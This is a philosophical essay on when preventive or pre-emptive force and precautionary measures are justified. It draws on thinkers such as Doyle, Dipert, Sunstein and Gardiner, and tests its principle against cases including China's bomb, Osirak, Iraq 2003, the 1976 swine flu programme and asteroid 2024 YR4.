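The political scientist Michael Doyle, a former UN official, set out four standards in a talk published as the Carnegie Council's *Striking First* (2008): lethality, likelihood, legitimacy and legality. Lethality is the size of the expected harm, and likelihood is the chance that it will happen. Legitimacy covers proportionality, using no more force than necessary, acting only at the last clear chance, and deliberating with others. Legality concerns whether the other side has broken the law and whether the response is as lawful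 as possible. For example, a blockade respects another country's sovereignty more than an invasion does.

Lethality and likelihood correspond to L and p, and legitimacy includes C. Doyle does not say how to combine his standards, which he calls an invitation to better deliberation, "not a recipe". This makes them more flexible than the formula but harder to test, because two people can apply all four honestly and disagree without either making a mistake. He is more specific about the procedure for a case in which a terrorist group has a nuclear weapon and its host country refuses to act. An American president would go to Congress, then to the Security Council, and, after an unreasonable veto, back to Congress for a declaration of war. The president would then try diplomacy one last time before a narrow strike designed to spare civilians.

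McMahan, in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, agrees with most of this but thinks Doyle largely overlooks an important moral constraint, only hinting at it when he refers to a "responsible party". The formula also leaves out this constraint unless one weights the deaths according to who is liable.

Eric Posner and Alan Sykes (2005), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, use an economic model to ask when the law should let states use force against "rogue" states. They argue that under certain conditions it may be proper to extend self-defence beyond imminent threats. They are asking which law is best, which is slightly different from asking which decision is best in one case. A law also has to work when governments with poor evidence use it, so a good law could set a higher threshold than would be right for an unusually well-informed government.

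Dipert sets the highest standard of evidence. He thinks the case for preventive war grows with the probability of the attack, the harm it would do and the danger of waiting, but that each of these must reach a minimum. The evidence of hostility and of dangerous weapons must be overwhelming and "all but certain". A more serious threat lowers the standard somewhat, but never enough to let a government go to war because an attack is "somewhat likely". This standard would forbid the strike at a probability of 20% in the worked example. It would also forbid a strike at that probability if everybody on Earth might die, which is much harder to accept.

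Dipert used computer simulations to try to quantify the standard. In each simulation, two players repeatedly chose whether to attack each other. Some players mostly retaliated, with occasional unprovoked attacks. Others also struck first some of the time when the opponent was about to attack, and sometimes did so by mistake. These preventive players often did better, and with some settings total destruction was lower. But when mistaken strikes rose much above 10%, total destruction increased. Dipert infers that a government should be about 90% accurate, though he notes that this figure was very sensitive to the values he chose.

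The simulations are a useful challenge to Luban's view that a general permission would cause too many wars. But the players who attacked first knew something about their opponent's next move, which governments find hard to know, and the loser of one round could always play the next. How accuracy is measured also matters. Of the plants the test flagged, 91% were harmless, even though it wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless plants, which sounds far better than 90% accuracy.

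### Four tests

Together, these points give a fairly definite principle. A government may act first only if the expected harm it would avert exceeds the weighted harm it would cause, even at the lowest probability of catastrophe that the evidence reasonably supports, and if no other option, including waiting, is likely to do better. A government that wanted to bomb Sudland could still appear to satisfy this principle by choosing convenient numbers. Four tests would make that harder.

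**Did the government fix the trigger in advance?** Before any dispute with Sudland, Norland should write down its threshold, the evidence it would accept and the group of cases it would use for the base rate. This makes it much harder to choose a base rate later because it supports the decision Norland wants. The trigger should describe a level of harm and not just a type of weapon. Dipert, for example, doubted that biological weapons were a severe enough threat, partly because they are difficult to disperse, but an engineered virus that spread between people would not have that limitation.

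Dipert objects to announcing such triggers, because an enemy could arm until just short of them or hide whatever would set them off. Norland could instead leave a sealed copy of its triggers with a court, so that reviewers could check later whether it had followed them. But sealed triggers would not reassure Norland's neighbours, so the choice depends on whether Norland is more worried about evasion or about frightening countries that mean no harm.

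**Would the government accept a rival following the same rule?** Dipert suggests describing the situation in general terms, without names, and asking what would happen if every nation always launched a preventive war in those circumstances. Norland probably has laboratories that study dangerous viruses to make vaccines. If its rule would let Sudland bomb them on equally good evidence, Norland should either change the rule or open the laboratories to inspection.

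The answer still depends on assumptions about the world. Dipert argues that if democracies rarely fight unjust wars, and if force can create democracies, this test would favour some preventive wars. He acknowledges evidence against the first assumption, and the occupation of Iraq gave little support to the second.

A rule for pre-emptive intervention can be tested against past cases. A fair test needs to include false alarms as well as famous disasters, and to use only what people knew at the time. Otherwise supporters will choose Hitler in 1936 and opponents will choose Iraq in 2003. Suppose a rule would have led to five strikes, one of them against a real threat. With the figures in the worked example, it would have saved 500,000 expected lives and caused 250,000 expected deaths. If each death it caused counted five times as much as a life saved, the rule would have done much more harm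 than good. The test would also have to count the real threats the rule missed. It is weakest for extinction, because no past case exists in which the threat was real and nobody stopped it.

**Can anyone check the decision afterwards?** Like Buchanan and Keohane, Doyle wants a review after the strike. He proposes that both a national and an international commission conduct it. The commissions could compare Norland's written estimates with what they found in Sudland. Norland would need a plan for preserving that evidence before it bombed the plant. If it had none, that would be a reason to prefer a method that left more of the plant intact, such as sabotage or seizure.

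It can also help to put the case to other countries beforehand. Dipert doesn't think a government needs the Security Council's approval, but he says that failing to persuade friendly countries with their own intelligence services is strong evidence that the case isn't good enough. Reviewers should also look at more than one decision. If Norland says a plant has a 20% chance of making weapons and it turns out to be harmless, the estimate may have been perfectly good. But if Norland has said 20% about fifty plants and only one was making weapons, its analysts are exaggerating. To find that out, reviewers would need the estimates for the plants Norland left alone.

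## How the principle compares with precautionary policy

Health and environmental regulators already use the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of the motive for it to substances such as asbestos. Regulators often disregarded the risk of lung disease while they lacked proof of the cause, and when the proof came it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Bostrom makes much the same argument against waiting, as did the leaders who took their countries into Iraq in 2003.

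### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under this principle, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, a state may not use the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. A government can still decline to act for other reasons, such as the expense.

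The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which academics and environmental campaigners agreed, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Suppose a company in Norland wants to breed new viruses to develop vaccines. Under the Rio version, the government could not delay requiring cheap air filters just because scientists disagreed about whether the viruses would spread. The Wingspread version would require the company to show that the work was safe.

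The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version. A damage condition specifies the kind of harm, a knowledge condition specifies how good the evidence must be, and a remedy specifies what to do when both conditions hold. Proposals for striking first have these parts too:

| Principle | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures |
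| Wingspread Statement | Harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| Bostrom's 2002 proposal | Existential catastrophe | Catastrophe highly probable if nobody acts | Force, once persuasion has failed |
| American strategy of 2002 | Attack by terrorists or rogue states, above all with weapons of mass destruction | Time and place of the attack may be uncertain | Force, if necessary |

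The Rio version allows action on weak evidence, but its remedy is mild. The American strategy allowed drastic action on similarly weak evidence, which is the most dangerous combination. The European Environment Agency, in its discussion of the precautionary principle, considers requiring different strengths of evidence for different purposes. Under that approach, a suspicion could be enough to justify installing air filters but far too little to justify a military strike.

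### The objection that precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong precaution contradicts itself, because the measures it requires usually create risks of their own. If Norland's company breeds new viruses, one might escape. But if the government forbids the work, people might die because a vaccine came too late. The ban then needs proof of safety as much as the research does, so the government may neither allow the work nor forbid it. The same problem arises with Sudland's plant, since bombing it might start a war but leaving it alone might lead to a plague.

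The Wingspread Statement partly anticipated this, because it also requires an examination of all the alternatives, including no action. But once a government compares the risks of every alternative, it matters much less which side has the burden of proof.

Sunstein would keep a narrower principle for catastrophes. Regulators may take special measures against a catastrophic outcome even if they cannot estimate its likelihood, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. But they must consider what the measures cost and whether the measures could themselves cause a catastrophe. He would also pay something to avoid irreversible harm while people are still learning about a risk. This reasoning supports paying for inspectors in Sudland but gives little support for bombing it.

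In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts the principle in a different way. He starts from the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Anyone who always followed it would hardly dare to cross a road. Gardiner therefore applies it only under certain conditions, most of which he takes from John Rawls:

- The people deciding have no reliable information about the probabilities.
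- They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes that they could not accept.
- All the outcomes they consider are realistic possibilities.

According to Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of precaution for climate decisions, scholars seem to agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm, though they disagree about much else. This requirement would rule out Pascal's mugger without a numerical threshold. But it is harder to apply to a rumour about a secret plant, because someone has to decide whether the rumour is realistic without reliable probabilities.

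A ban on creating deadly viruses in Norland's own laboratories could meet all four conditions if the research had little other value. Bombing Sudland would not, unless it were certain to work. At worst, Sudland would still release the virus after the bombing had killed another 50,000 people, which is worse than if it released the virus without being bombed. Maximin would therefore favour doing nothing, however likely the attack was. Licensing has the same problem if somebody can evade it, since the worst outcome is then a plague plus the cost of the licences. Gardiner's conditions exclude cases in which no option guarantees an acceptable minimum. This protects his principle from Sunstein's objection, but it also means that the principle does not apply to many of the hardest cases.

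Some philosophers doubt that precaution has any common core. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation fit people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's rule does, and that it makes little sense to rank precautionary principles by strength. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) reports that philosophers often deny that there is a single precautionary principle, but increasingly advocate a special principle for possible catastrophes. Agreement on such a principle would settle little about first strikes, because people could accept special measures against catastrophes and still deny that war should be one of them.

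### The Iraq war as precaution

Two months before the United States published its new strategy, spiked's *Precaution goes to war* (2002) pointed out that Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, was talking like an environmentalist. He worried about "unknown unknowns" in the war on terror, a phrase a leading British advocate of precaution had used about genetically modified crops.

*Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) makes this comparison in detail. It quotes President Bush's 2002 warning that "if we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long". That year, the European Union's environment commissioner said that people who smell smoke do not wait until the house is burning down. Some politicians favoured precaution on one issue but wanted more evidence on the other. Bush opposed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change partly because scientific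 knowledge was incomplete, while Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister and a leading Green, asked whether there were new and definite findings about Iraq. Neither man was necessarily inconsistent, since a limit on emissions and an invasion are very different remedies.

Stern and Wiener consider a policy more precautionary the earlier it comes and the more stringent it is. By that measure, preventive war is an extreme form of precaution. The economist Olivier Godard objected that the Iraq war did not fit more sophisticated versions of the principle, such as the European Commission's from 2000. Under that version, measures are provisional, must be proportionate, and require scientific risk analysis and a comparison of costs and benefits. Stern and Wiener reply that the war fits the more aggressive versions, which lack these safeguards. Both claims seem right, and together they are a good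 argument for the safeguards.

Tony Blair, the British prime minister, defended the war this way in a March 2004 speech. He accepted that sensible people could think Saddam Hussein posed no immediate threat and could be contained, but argued that the consequences could be much worse if they were wrong than if he was. Runciman (2004), in *The Precautionary Principle*, summarises this as the view that it is better to be "sorry but safe". Like Sunstein, he thinks such reasoning can justify anything. He points out that Blair argued for taking precautions against disaster and, in the same speech, said this was no time to "err on the side of caution".

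Runciman allows that a danger to all human life, such as a ten-mile-wide asteroid, might belong in a category of its own even if the chance of disaster were slight. Blair called the threat of terrorism "existential", but Runciman replies that terrorism threatened people's way of life, not the survival of the species. Governments could therefore still compare the harm terrorists might do with the harm of trying to stop them. Anyone who defends a special rule for existential threats needs to define "existential" narrowly enough to exclude threats to a way of life.

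Runciman argues that a better case for the war would have compared the risks people could predict. Nobody knew whether terrorists were more likely to get nuclear weapons from Iraq, North Korea or Pakistan, but a war with Iraq was clearly the least dangerous of the three, and it would be less dangerous then than in five or ten years. Asked in private "why Saddam?", Blair reportedly answered, "Because we can." This argument helps a government choose which country to attack, but it doesn't show that attacking any of them is better than attacking none. Runciman adds that the government would have needed to show it had taken the risks of the aftermath seriously, and he saw little sign of that.

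Prospect's *War and democracy* criticises Runciman for never fully explaining how to handle new risks that nobody can calculate. The economist John Quiggin comes closer to an answer in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004). He argues that people should adopt rules against starting preventive wars because they know too little about the consequences of war and overestimate their own capabilities. Critics replied that people know equally little about the consequences of not going to war. Quiggin thinks the two cases only seem symmetrical. One reason to agree is that a government that overrates its army will err mostly in favour of war. With a new kind of virus, though, the consequences of waiting could be as hard to foresee as those of bombing.

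### The risks a remedy creates

Stern and Wiener would judge a precaution by all its likely effects, weighing the reduction in the risk it targets and any incidental benefits against its costs and the new risks it creates. They accept that even a low probability of banned weapons in Iraq could have justified the invasion beforehand, if its costs and side effects had also looked small. But they doubt that anyone in government did the calculation carefully.

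Outside experts did try to estimate the Iraq war's costs and benefits. A pre-invasion study forecast $125 billion in spending and about 35,000 deaths over thirty years. A 2005 study estimated that the war had already cost about $268 billion and killed about 32,000 people. Both counted as a benefit the lives of Iraqis whom Saddam Hussein would otherwise have killed, but neither estimated how much the war might increase terrorism.

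Stern and Wiener list new risks from the invasion of Iraq, including more recruits for terrorist groups, an army too busy to deal with other threats, and allies who would not believe the next warning. The invasion could also have spread the weapons it was meant to remove, because it took months to prepare, which left ample time to hide or move them. After the war, the Iraqi authorities reported the theft of 380 tons of high explosives that international inspectors had sealed. Stern and Wiener point out that the danger of spreading weapons would have been greater if Iraq had really possessed the ones the invasion was meant to remove.

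The same could happen in Sudland. If the virus already existed, an air raid might scatter it or persuade a frightened general to use it. In the threshold model, bombing would then be least effective when the threat was most real. As Stern and Wiener argue, proof of a threat is neither sufficient nor always necessary to justify an intervention.

An enemy can also adapt. When airports installed metal detectors, terrorists found other ways to attack aircraft, and when governments put concrete barriers around embassies, terrorists built larger bombs. Companies also look for ways around regulations, but they rarely retaliate with deadly violence.

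### What changes when the remedy is force

A preventive war can begin as early as a precautionary measure, when the evidence is often as weak as the evidence regulators have, but it does at least as much damage as a pre-emptive strike.

The harms also fall on different people. Runciman argues that precaution about the climate can kill people, as it did in Iraq, because limits on emissions can slow economic growth in poor countries, where people need it to live longer. If the gloomy forecasts turned out to be wrong, those limits would have led to deaths for little or no gain. He is right, but there is still a moral difference. A government that limits emissions restricts its own citizens too and can compensate those who lose most, whereas a government that bombs a foreign city directly kills people who may have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack.

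Licensing rules, unlike a bombing, can be withdrawn if later studies show that the virus cannot spread. But regulation can also do irreversible harm, as when people die because a ban delayed a vaccine. The better guide is therefore to favour measures that a government can still undo when it learns more.

The burden of proof may be the most important difference. Advocates of precaution want a company to show that its product is safe before selling it, because the company will profit from the product and probably knows most about it. The American and British governments put a similar burden on Saddam Hussein, who had to show that Iraq had no banned weapons. Stern and Wiener explain that this was hard because people would have suspected him of hiding more weapons if he had disclosed some, and accused him of stonewalling if he had denied having any. The penalty for failing was an invasion, and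 most of the people who suffered from it had no say in his answer. A fair demand for proof would have to specify in advance what proof would be enough, and would need a penalty well short of war.

Decisions about precaution also involve more people. The Wingspread Statement calls for an open and democratic process that includes everyone who might be affected. Norland could hold hearings on laboratory licences, and a company could challenge a refusal in court, but Norland could not realistically consult the people of Sudland before deciding whether to bomb them.

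Even within one government, regulation can face a stricter check than war. In 1981 President Reagan ordered a review of the costs and benefits of new federal regulations, and a White House office can send back proposals if their analysis is inadequate. Stern and Wiener found no public sign of a similar review for military action against terrorism. The United States could therefore invade Iraq without the kind of analysis it required for a new pollution rule. Stern and Wiener propose creating a review body with its own experts, and a similar one for the UN Security Council.

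The main objection is that a review takes time. Stern and Wiener answer that analysts could study likely scenarios in advance, and that the Iraq war took months to prepare anyway. A more serious weakness is that White House reviewers would work for the president. They might stop a careless proposal from the Pentagon, but probably not a war that the president already wanted. The outside reviewers whom Buchanan and Keohane propose would therefore still be needed.

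### Does early precaution make a last resort rarer?

If precaution works, fewer dangers should become urgent enough for anyone to consider force. If Norland and Sudland had both accepted inspections before either could make the virus, there might have been no secret plant to bomb. Inspections also produce records of which plants exist and what they normally do, so an intelligence service would raise fewer false alarms.

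But rules also create new disputes, because some countries will break them or refuse to sign. Suppose that without rules, ten countries would each build a dangerous plant, and other countries would bomb four of the plants. A licensing treaty cuts the plants to five and the bombings to two. However, eight other countries refuse to let in inspectors, and treaty members bomb two of them on suspicion. The world is safer from viruses, but there are still four bombings.

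Iraq is an example of precaution that may have succeeded without preventing a war. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its banned weapons and sent inspectors to check. Americans who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had essentially destroyed the weapons soon after the first war. But the inspectors could not prove this to everyone's satisfaction, and the remaining doubts became part of the case for invading. Iraq is an imperfect test of precaution because its military defeat helped make the inspections possible. Still, it suggests that precaution makes force rarer only if a country that complies can prove it and is then left alone.

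A government that knows it can always use force later may also put less effort into preventing the danger by milder means. Philosophers have debated this risk at length in the context of climate change.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate and climate scientist, revived interest in one method, which is to inject sulphate particles into the stratosphere. Like a first strike, solar geoengineering would be drastic and could harm innocent people, so it would need a lesser-evil justification. But there would be no enemy to stop, and it would affect almost everyone.

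Crutzen thought it would be far better to cut emissions. But global carbon emissions had risen by almost 30% between 1990 and 2005, and he called the hope of decisive action "a pious wish". Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, sets out the argument that many people drew from this failure:

1. If countries keep failing to cut emissions, people may one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering, probably at least forty years from now.
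2. Both would be bad, but geoengineering would be less bad, so they should choose it.
3. They will be able to choose it only if scientists start serious research now.
4. Scientists should therefore start now.

This is very close to Bostrom's case for readiness.

Gardiner thinks the argument takes too much for granted. Future people might have other options, especially if governments spent the money on clean energy or on helping those whom climate change will hurt most. Even in an emergency, a government would need good evidence that catastrophe was close, that the particles would prevent it, and that their side effects would be much less harmful than the catastrophe. Norland has to answer much the same questions before it bombs Sudland.

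Gardiner also worries that the research would be hard to stop. Large projects tend to continue once they have started, partly because people want to justify the money they have spent, and partly because the project creates institutions whose job is to promote it. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, proposed to address this concern by allowing research while scientists agreed to a moratorium on tests and deployment. Gardiner replies that a rogue government could use the published results anyway, and asks why the rest of humanity should leave such a decision to an informal agreement among scientists.

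This is more worrying because the technique appears to be cheap. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* says that the popular economics book *SuperFreakonomics* (2009) brought the idea to a wide audience by promoting it as a far cheaper solution. Gardiner objects that such estimates seem to count only the cost of delivering the sulphur, not its side effects, and that the technique would do nothing to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. If one country could afford to act alone, the unilateralist's curse would also apply, and the country that acted would probably be one that had underestimated the side effects.

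Gardiner's most distinctive objection is that the argument appeals to people who stand to gain from it. The present generation in rich countries benefits from burning fossil fuels, while much of the harm will fall on poor countries and people not yet born. The argument lets rich countries pay for some research and put off cutting emissions, which is suspiciously convenient for them. This does not show that the argument is false, but Gardiner treats it as a reason for closer scrutiny. Supporters of a first strike deserve the same scrutiny if their own government's negligence helped create the emergency.

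Defenders reply that if the only alternative to catastrophe were a less harmful intervention, people should choose it, which is hard to deny. Preston (2011), in *Re-Thinking the Unthinkable*, describes a strong presumption in environmental ethics against geoengineering and considers whether such lesser-evil arguments are a reason to suspend that presumption. But Gardiner is mainly asking what people should do now, while they still have other choices.

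In *Geoengineering*, Wagner answers the related objection that research creates a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they expect protection from the consequences. He points out that people usually raise this objection only against policies they already dislike. Some conservatives, for example, argue that access to abortion encourages unprotected sex. This is a fair criticism of people who use the argument selectively, but it does not show whether research would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Making public funding for the research depend on progress in cutting emissions could reduce the risk, although a government that believed an emergency was close would probably drop that condition.

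## How the principle fares against past cases

Governments have faced choices like Norland's several times, and five of those cases make a reasonable test of the principle: the American decision not to attack China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, Israel's raid on Osirak in 1981, the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, and the response to 2024 YR4, an asteroid that for a few weeks seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth. For each, we can ask how probable the catastrophe looked, what milder options remained, whether acting could have worked, and what happened afterwards.

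Hindsight is appropriate only for describing what happened afterwards. As Dipert argues, a decision to attack first can be right if the government had strong, objective grounds for it, even if the beliefs behind it turn out to be false.

### China's bomb, 1961–64

One of President Kennedy's advisers said Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* to show that Kennedy's officials seriously studied how to prevent it. They considered air raids, a blockade, sabotage by commandos from Taiwan, and a small nuclear weapon. The head of the arms control agency recalled Kennedy wondering whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear facilities.

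China was very likely to get the bomb if nobody stopped it, and in July 1963 American analysts expected a first test in 1964 or 1965. It was much less clear that China would cause a catastrophe with it. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied that question at length in 1963 and thought China "exceedingly unlikely" to use nuclear weapons first unless its mainland was under serious attack. The United States could devastate China, which could not strike back at American territory. Kennedy had called for action without any such analysis, and he probably never saw Johnson's. He seems to have treated the chance of a Chinese bomb as nearly the same as the chance of a catastrophe.

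Deterrence, the obvious milder option, was already in place. Kennedy also hoped the Soviet Union would help restrain China, or at least accept American action. His envoy raised the subject in Moscow in July 1963, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested and said having the bomb would make China "more restrained".

Robert Johnson then studied whether an attack could work, finishing in April 1964. Destroying the targets completely by bombing would take too many flights. A hundred commandos could badly damage a plant but not destroy it. At best, he thought, an attack would gain four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

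If a nuclear-armed China had a 0.1% chance of using the bomb in any given year, a five-year delay would avert only about half a percentage point of risk. To be worth that, the attack would have needed a very small chance of starting a war.

Robert Johnson also warned that the United States might not know all the targets, and he was more right than he realised. American analysts assumed that China would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. China used enriched uranium instead, which its plant at Lanzhou had been producing since January 1964, while Robert Johnson was saying that the plant might be impossible to complete. A commando raid that destroyed Baotou would not have stopped production at Lanzhou.

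On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that it was better to let China's first nuclear test happen than to launch an unprovoked attack alone. He was also running for re-election as the candidate of peace, so their analysis may not have determined his decision. China tested its bomb on 16 October, several months before the CIA's August estimate had suggested it could.

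China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and has not used them in more than sixty years. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. They are very probably right, but restraint also had a downside. Officials had feared that a Chinese bomb would lead other Asian countries to want one, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Pakistan then pursued its own bomb. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that India approved plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called off the raid at the last minute. Still, delaying China's bomb by a few years probably would not have prevented all this.

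### Osirak, 1981

Israel had better reason than Kennedy to fear the worst. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and after the raid Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. But some of the evidence against an Iraqi bomb was public too. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes only, and it was under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards that should have made it difficult to use for weapons. France also supplied the fuel and could have stopped if it caught Iraq cheating, so Israel could still have pressed France for tighter control.

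The Osirak raid was easy to carry out because Iraq's programme depended on one building. It killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. If an Iraqi bomb would have killed 100,000 people and the raid averted a tenth of that loss on average, the threshold probability for justifying those 11 deaths was only about 0.1%, leaving aside the risk of a wider war. By the simple formula, Osirak looks like an exceptionally strong case for a preventive strike.

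The case for the Osirak raid is weakest in assuming that the raid averted anything. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that it forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, despite the programme's gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, in The National Interest, summarises her evidence that before the raid Iraq's nuclear programme was drifting, its leaders' interest in weapons was "inconsistent at best", and the reactor was poorly suited to making them.

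The National Interest calls the raid counterproductive, a stronger verdict than "mixed effects". Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, so he might well have decided to build a bomb even without the raid, and with a working reactor he might have built it sooner. Nobody can know what would have happened, but if the raid raised the risk overall, its effectiveness was negative, and no probability of an Iraqi attack would have been high enough to justify it.

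Israel could have foreseen Iraq's reaction without the Iraqi records that historians used later, because Robert Johnson had predicted much the same about China in 1964. A hidden programme is also harder to stop the next time. According to Fuhrmann, some Iraqi nuclear sites survived the American bombing of 1991 partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* adds that such attacks can give the attacker a false sense of security.

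On the evidence of 1981, I think a reasonable government could have gone either way.

### Iraq, 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear part. Many governments that opposed the war also suspected that Iraq had kept some banned weapons, so the chance that it had them looked high. But the feared catastrophe was that Iraq would use them against the United States or give them to terrorists. The same agencies thought Saddam Hussein was holding back from such attacks for fear of giving the United States a reason for war, but might turn to them if he became desperate, and an invasion was the most likely way to make him desperate.

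The American Interest quotes the best-known argument for not waiting, which Condoleezza Rice made as national security adviser: "We don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud". This is a good reason not to wait for proof if the proof could be an explosion. But in Iraq, inspectors could also provide evidence. They had returned in November 2002, and in early March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for the other weapons, said his remaining work would take months.

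Waiting those months would have meant keeping an army in Kuwait through the summer. This would have been expensive and unpleasant, but the army could still have defeated Iraq in the autumn. Under the formula for waiting, such a small loss is a strong reason to delay.

According to Dipert, Walzer argued in the autumn of 2002 that his criteria did not yet permit war against Iraq, but would if Iraq refused to yield to more economic and diplomatic pressure. By March 2003, Iraq had yielded at least partly, since weapons inspectors were working there.

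The invaders did not find the weapons. The American-led search team reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, but that Saddam Hussein had wanted to resume work on banned weapons once sanctions ended. The sanctions were weakening, as defenders of the war say, but that was a reason to strengthen them, which would have been far cheaper than invading.

The American Interest drew a different lesson from the failure. It blamed the use of preventive force almost alone and for very ambitious ends, and argued that governments should keep such force as a more limited and more legitimate tool. It also expected that agreement on another preventive war would be "close to impossible", though the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 went ahead without it.

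### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976 a young soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The virus resembled the one scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests suggested that it had infected about 200 others on the base. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the United States. Vaccination was voluntary, so the plan was closer to precaution than to a first strike, but it still exposed healthy people to a drastic remedy for a harm that might never come.

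Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who later reviewed the programme for the government, found that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20%. The milder option was to make and store the vaccine, then start injections only if the virus appeared somewhere else. The objection was that influenza can cross a country in weeks, while vaccinating a population takes months.

Injections began on 1 October. By then the southern hemisphere had gone through its winter without an outbreak, and nobody had found the virus spreading beyond Fort Dix. The government stopped the programme on 16 December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. About 45 million people had been vaccinated. No pandemic came, but the vaccine caused about 450 extra cases of the syndrome, roughly one for every 100,000 people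 vaccinated, and around one in twenty of those patients died.

The programme has a worse reputation than the original decision deserves. Suppose a moderate pandemic would have killed 100,000 Americans, and the injections would have prevented a tenth of those deaths. If the probability of such a pandemic was 2%, the injections would have saved 200 lives in expectation, compared with 20 to 30 deaths from the syndrome. But if the quiet winter in the southern hemisphere had reduced the probability to 0.1%, the injections would have saved only 10 lives in expectation. Ordering the vaccine in March could therefore have been right even if starting to use it in October was wrong.

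Officials had not planned to reconsider the swine flu vaccination programme before it began. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised them for committing in March 1976 to both making the vaccine and giving it, when they only had to decide on manufacture. Even if officials had reconsidered in October, they did not expect Guillain-Barré syndrome, so they would have assumed that vaccination did almost no harm and gone ahead at almost any probability of a pandemic. A government that treats tens of millions of healthy people should allow for some harm that nobody has predicted.

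### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. The estimated probability that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 passed 1% in January 2025 and peaked at 3.1% in February. The Brighter Side of News' *Asteroid 2024 YR4 once feared to strike the Moon now appears harmless* describes that peak as the highest ever recorded for a possible asteroid impact. Within days, new observations reduced the estimate almost to zero.

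When an asteroid is going to miss the Earth, the estimated chance of a collision can be expected to rise and then collapse. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 1,270,000 kilometres long. The Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, lies on that line. If every point is equally likely, the chance of a collision is 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres, and if the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Then the line shrinks again, the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance falls to zero. If the estimates are sound, about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3.1% will miss.

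Space agencies and astronomers had agreed years earlier on what to do at each stage:

- At a 1% chance of impact, for an object more than 10 metres across, the International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning.
- At 1%, for an object more than 50 metres across that could hit within 50 years, space agencies start to plan possible missions.
- At 10%, for an object more than 20 metres across that could hit within 20 years, governments should start to prepare on the ground.

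None of these thresholds requires a rocket launch. The network issued its warning at the end of January, the agencies consulted one another, and astronomers kept observing. Nobody had to improvise a threshold while newspapers were reporting that a city might be destroyed. Waiting also avoided building a deflection system that someone could misuse, which was the danger Sagan and Ostro worried about.

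The agencies were fortunate that the evidence came quickly. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that the asteroid faded from view in the spring of 2025 with about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032, and that most people expected no new observations until 2028. If the chance of hitting the Earth had stayed at 3%, governments would have had to choose between preparing a mission on poor evidence and waiting until only four years remained.

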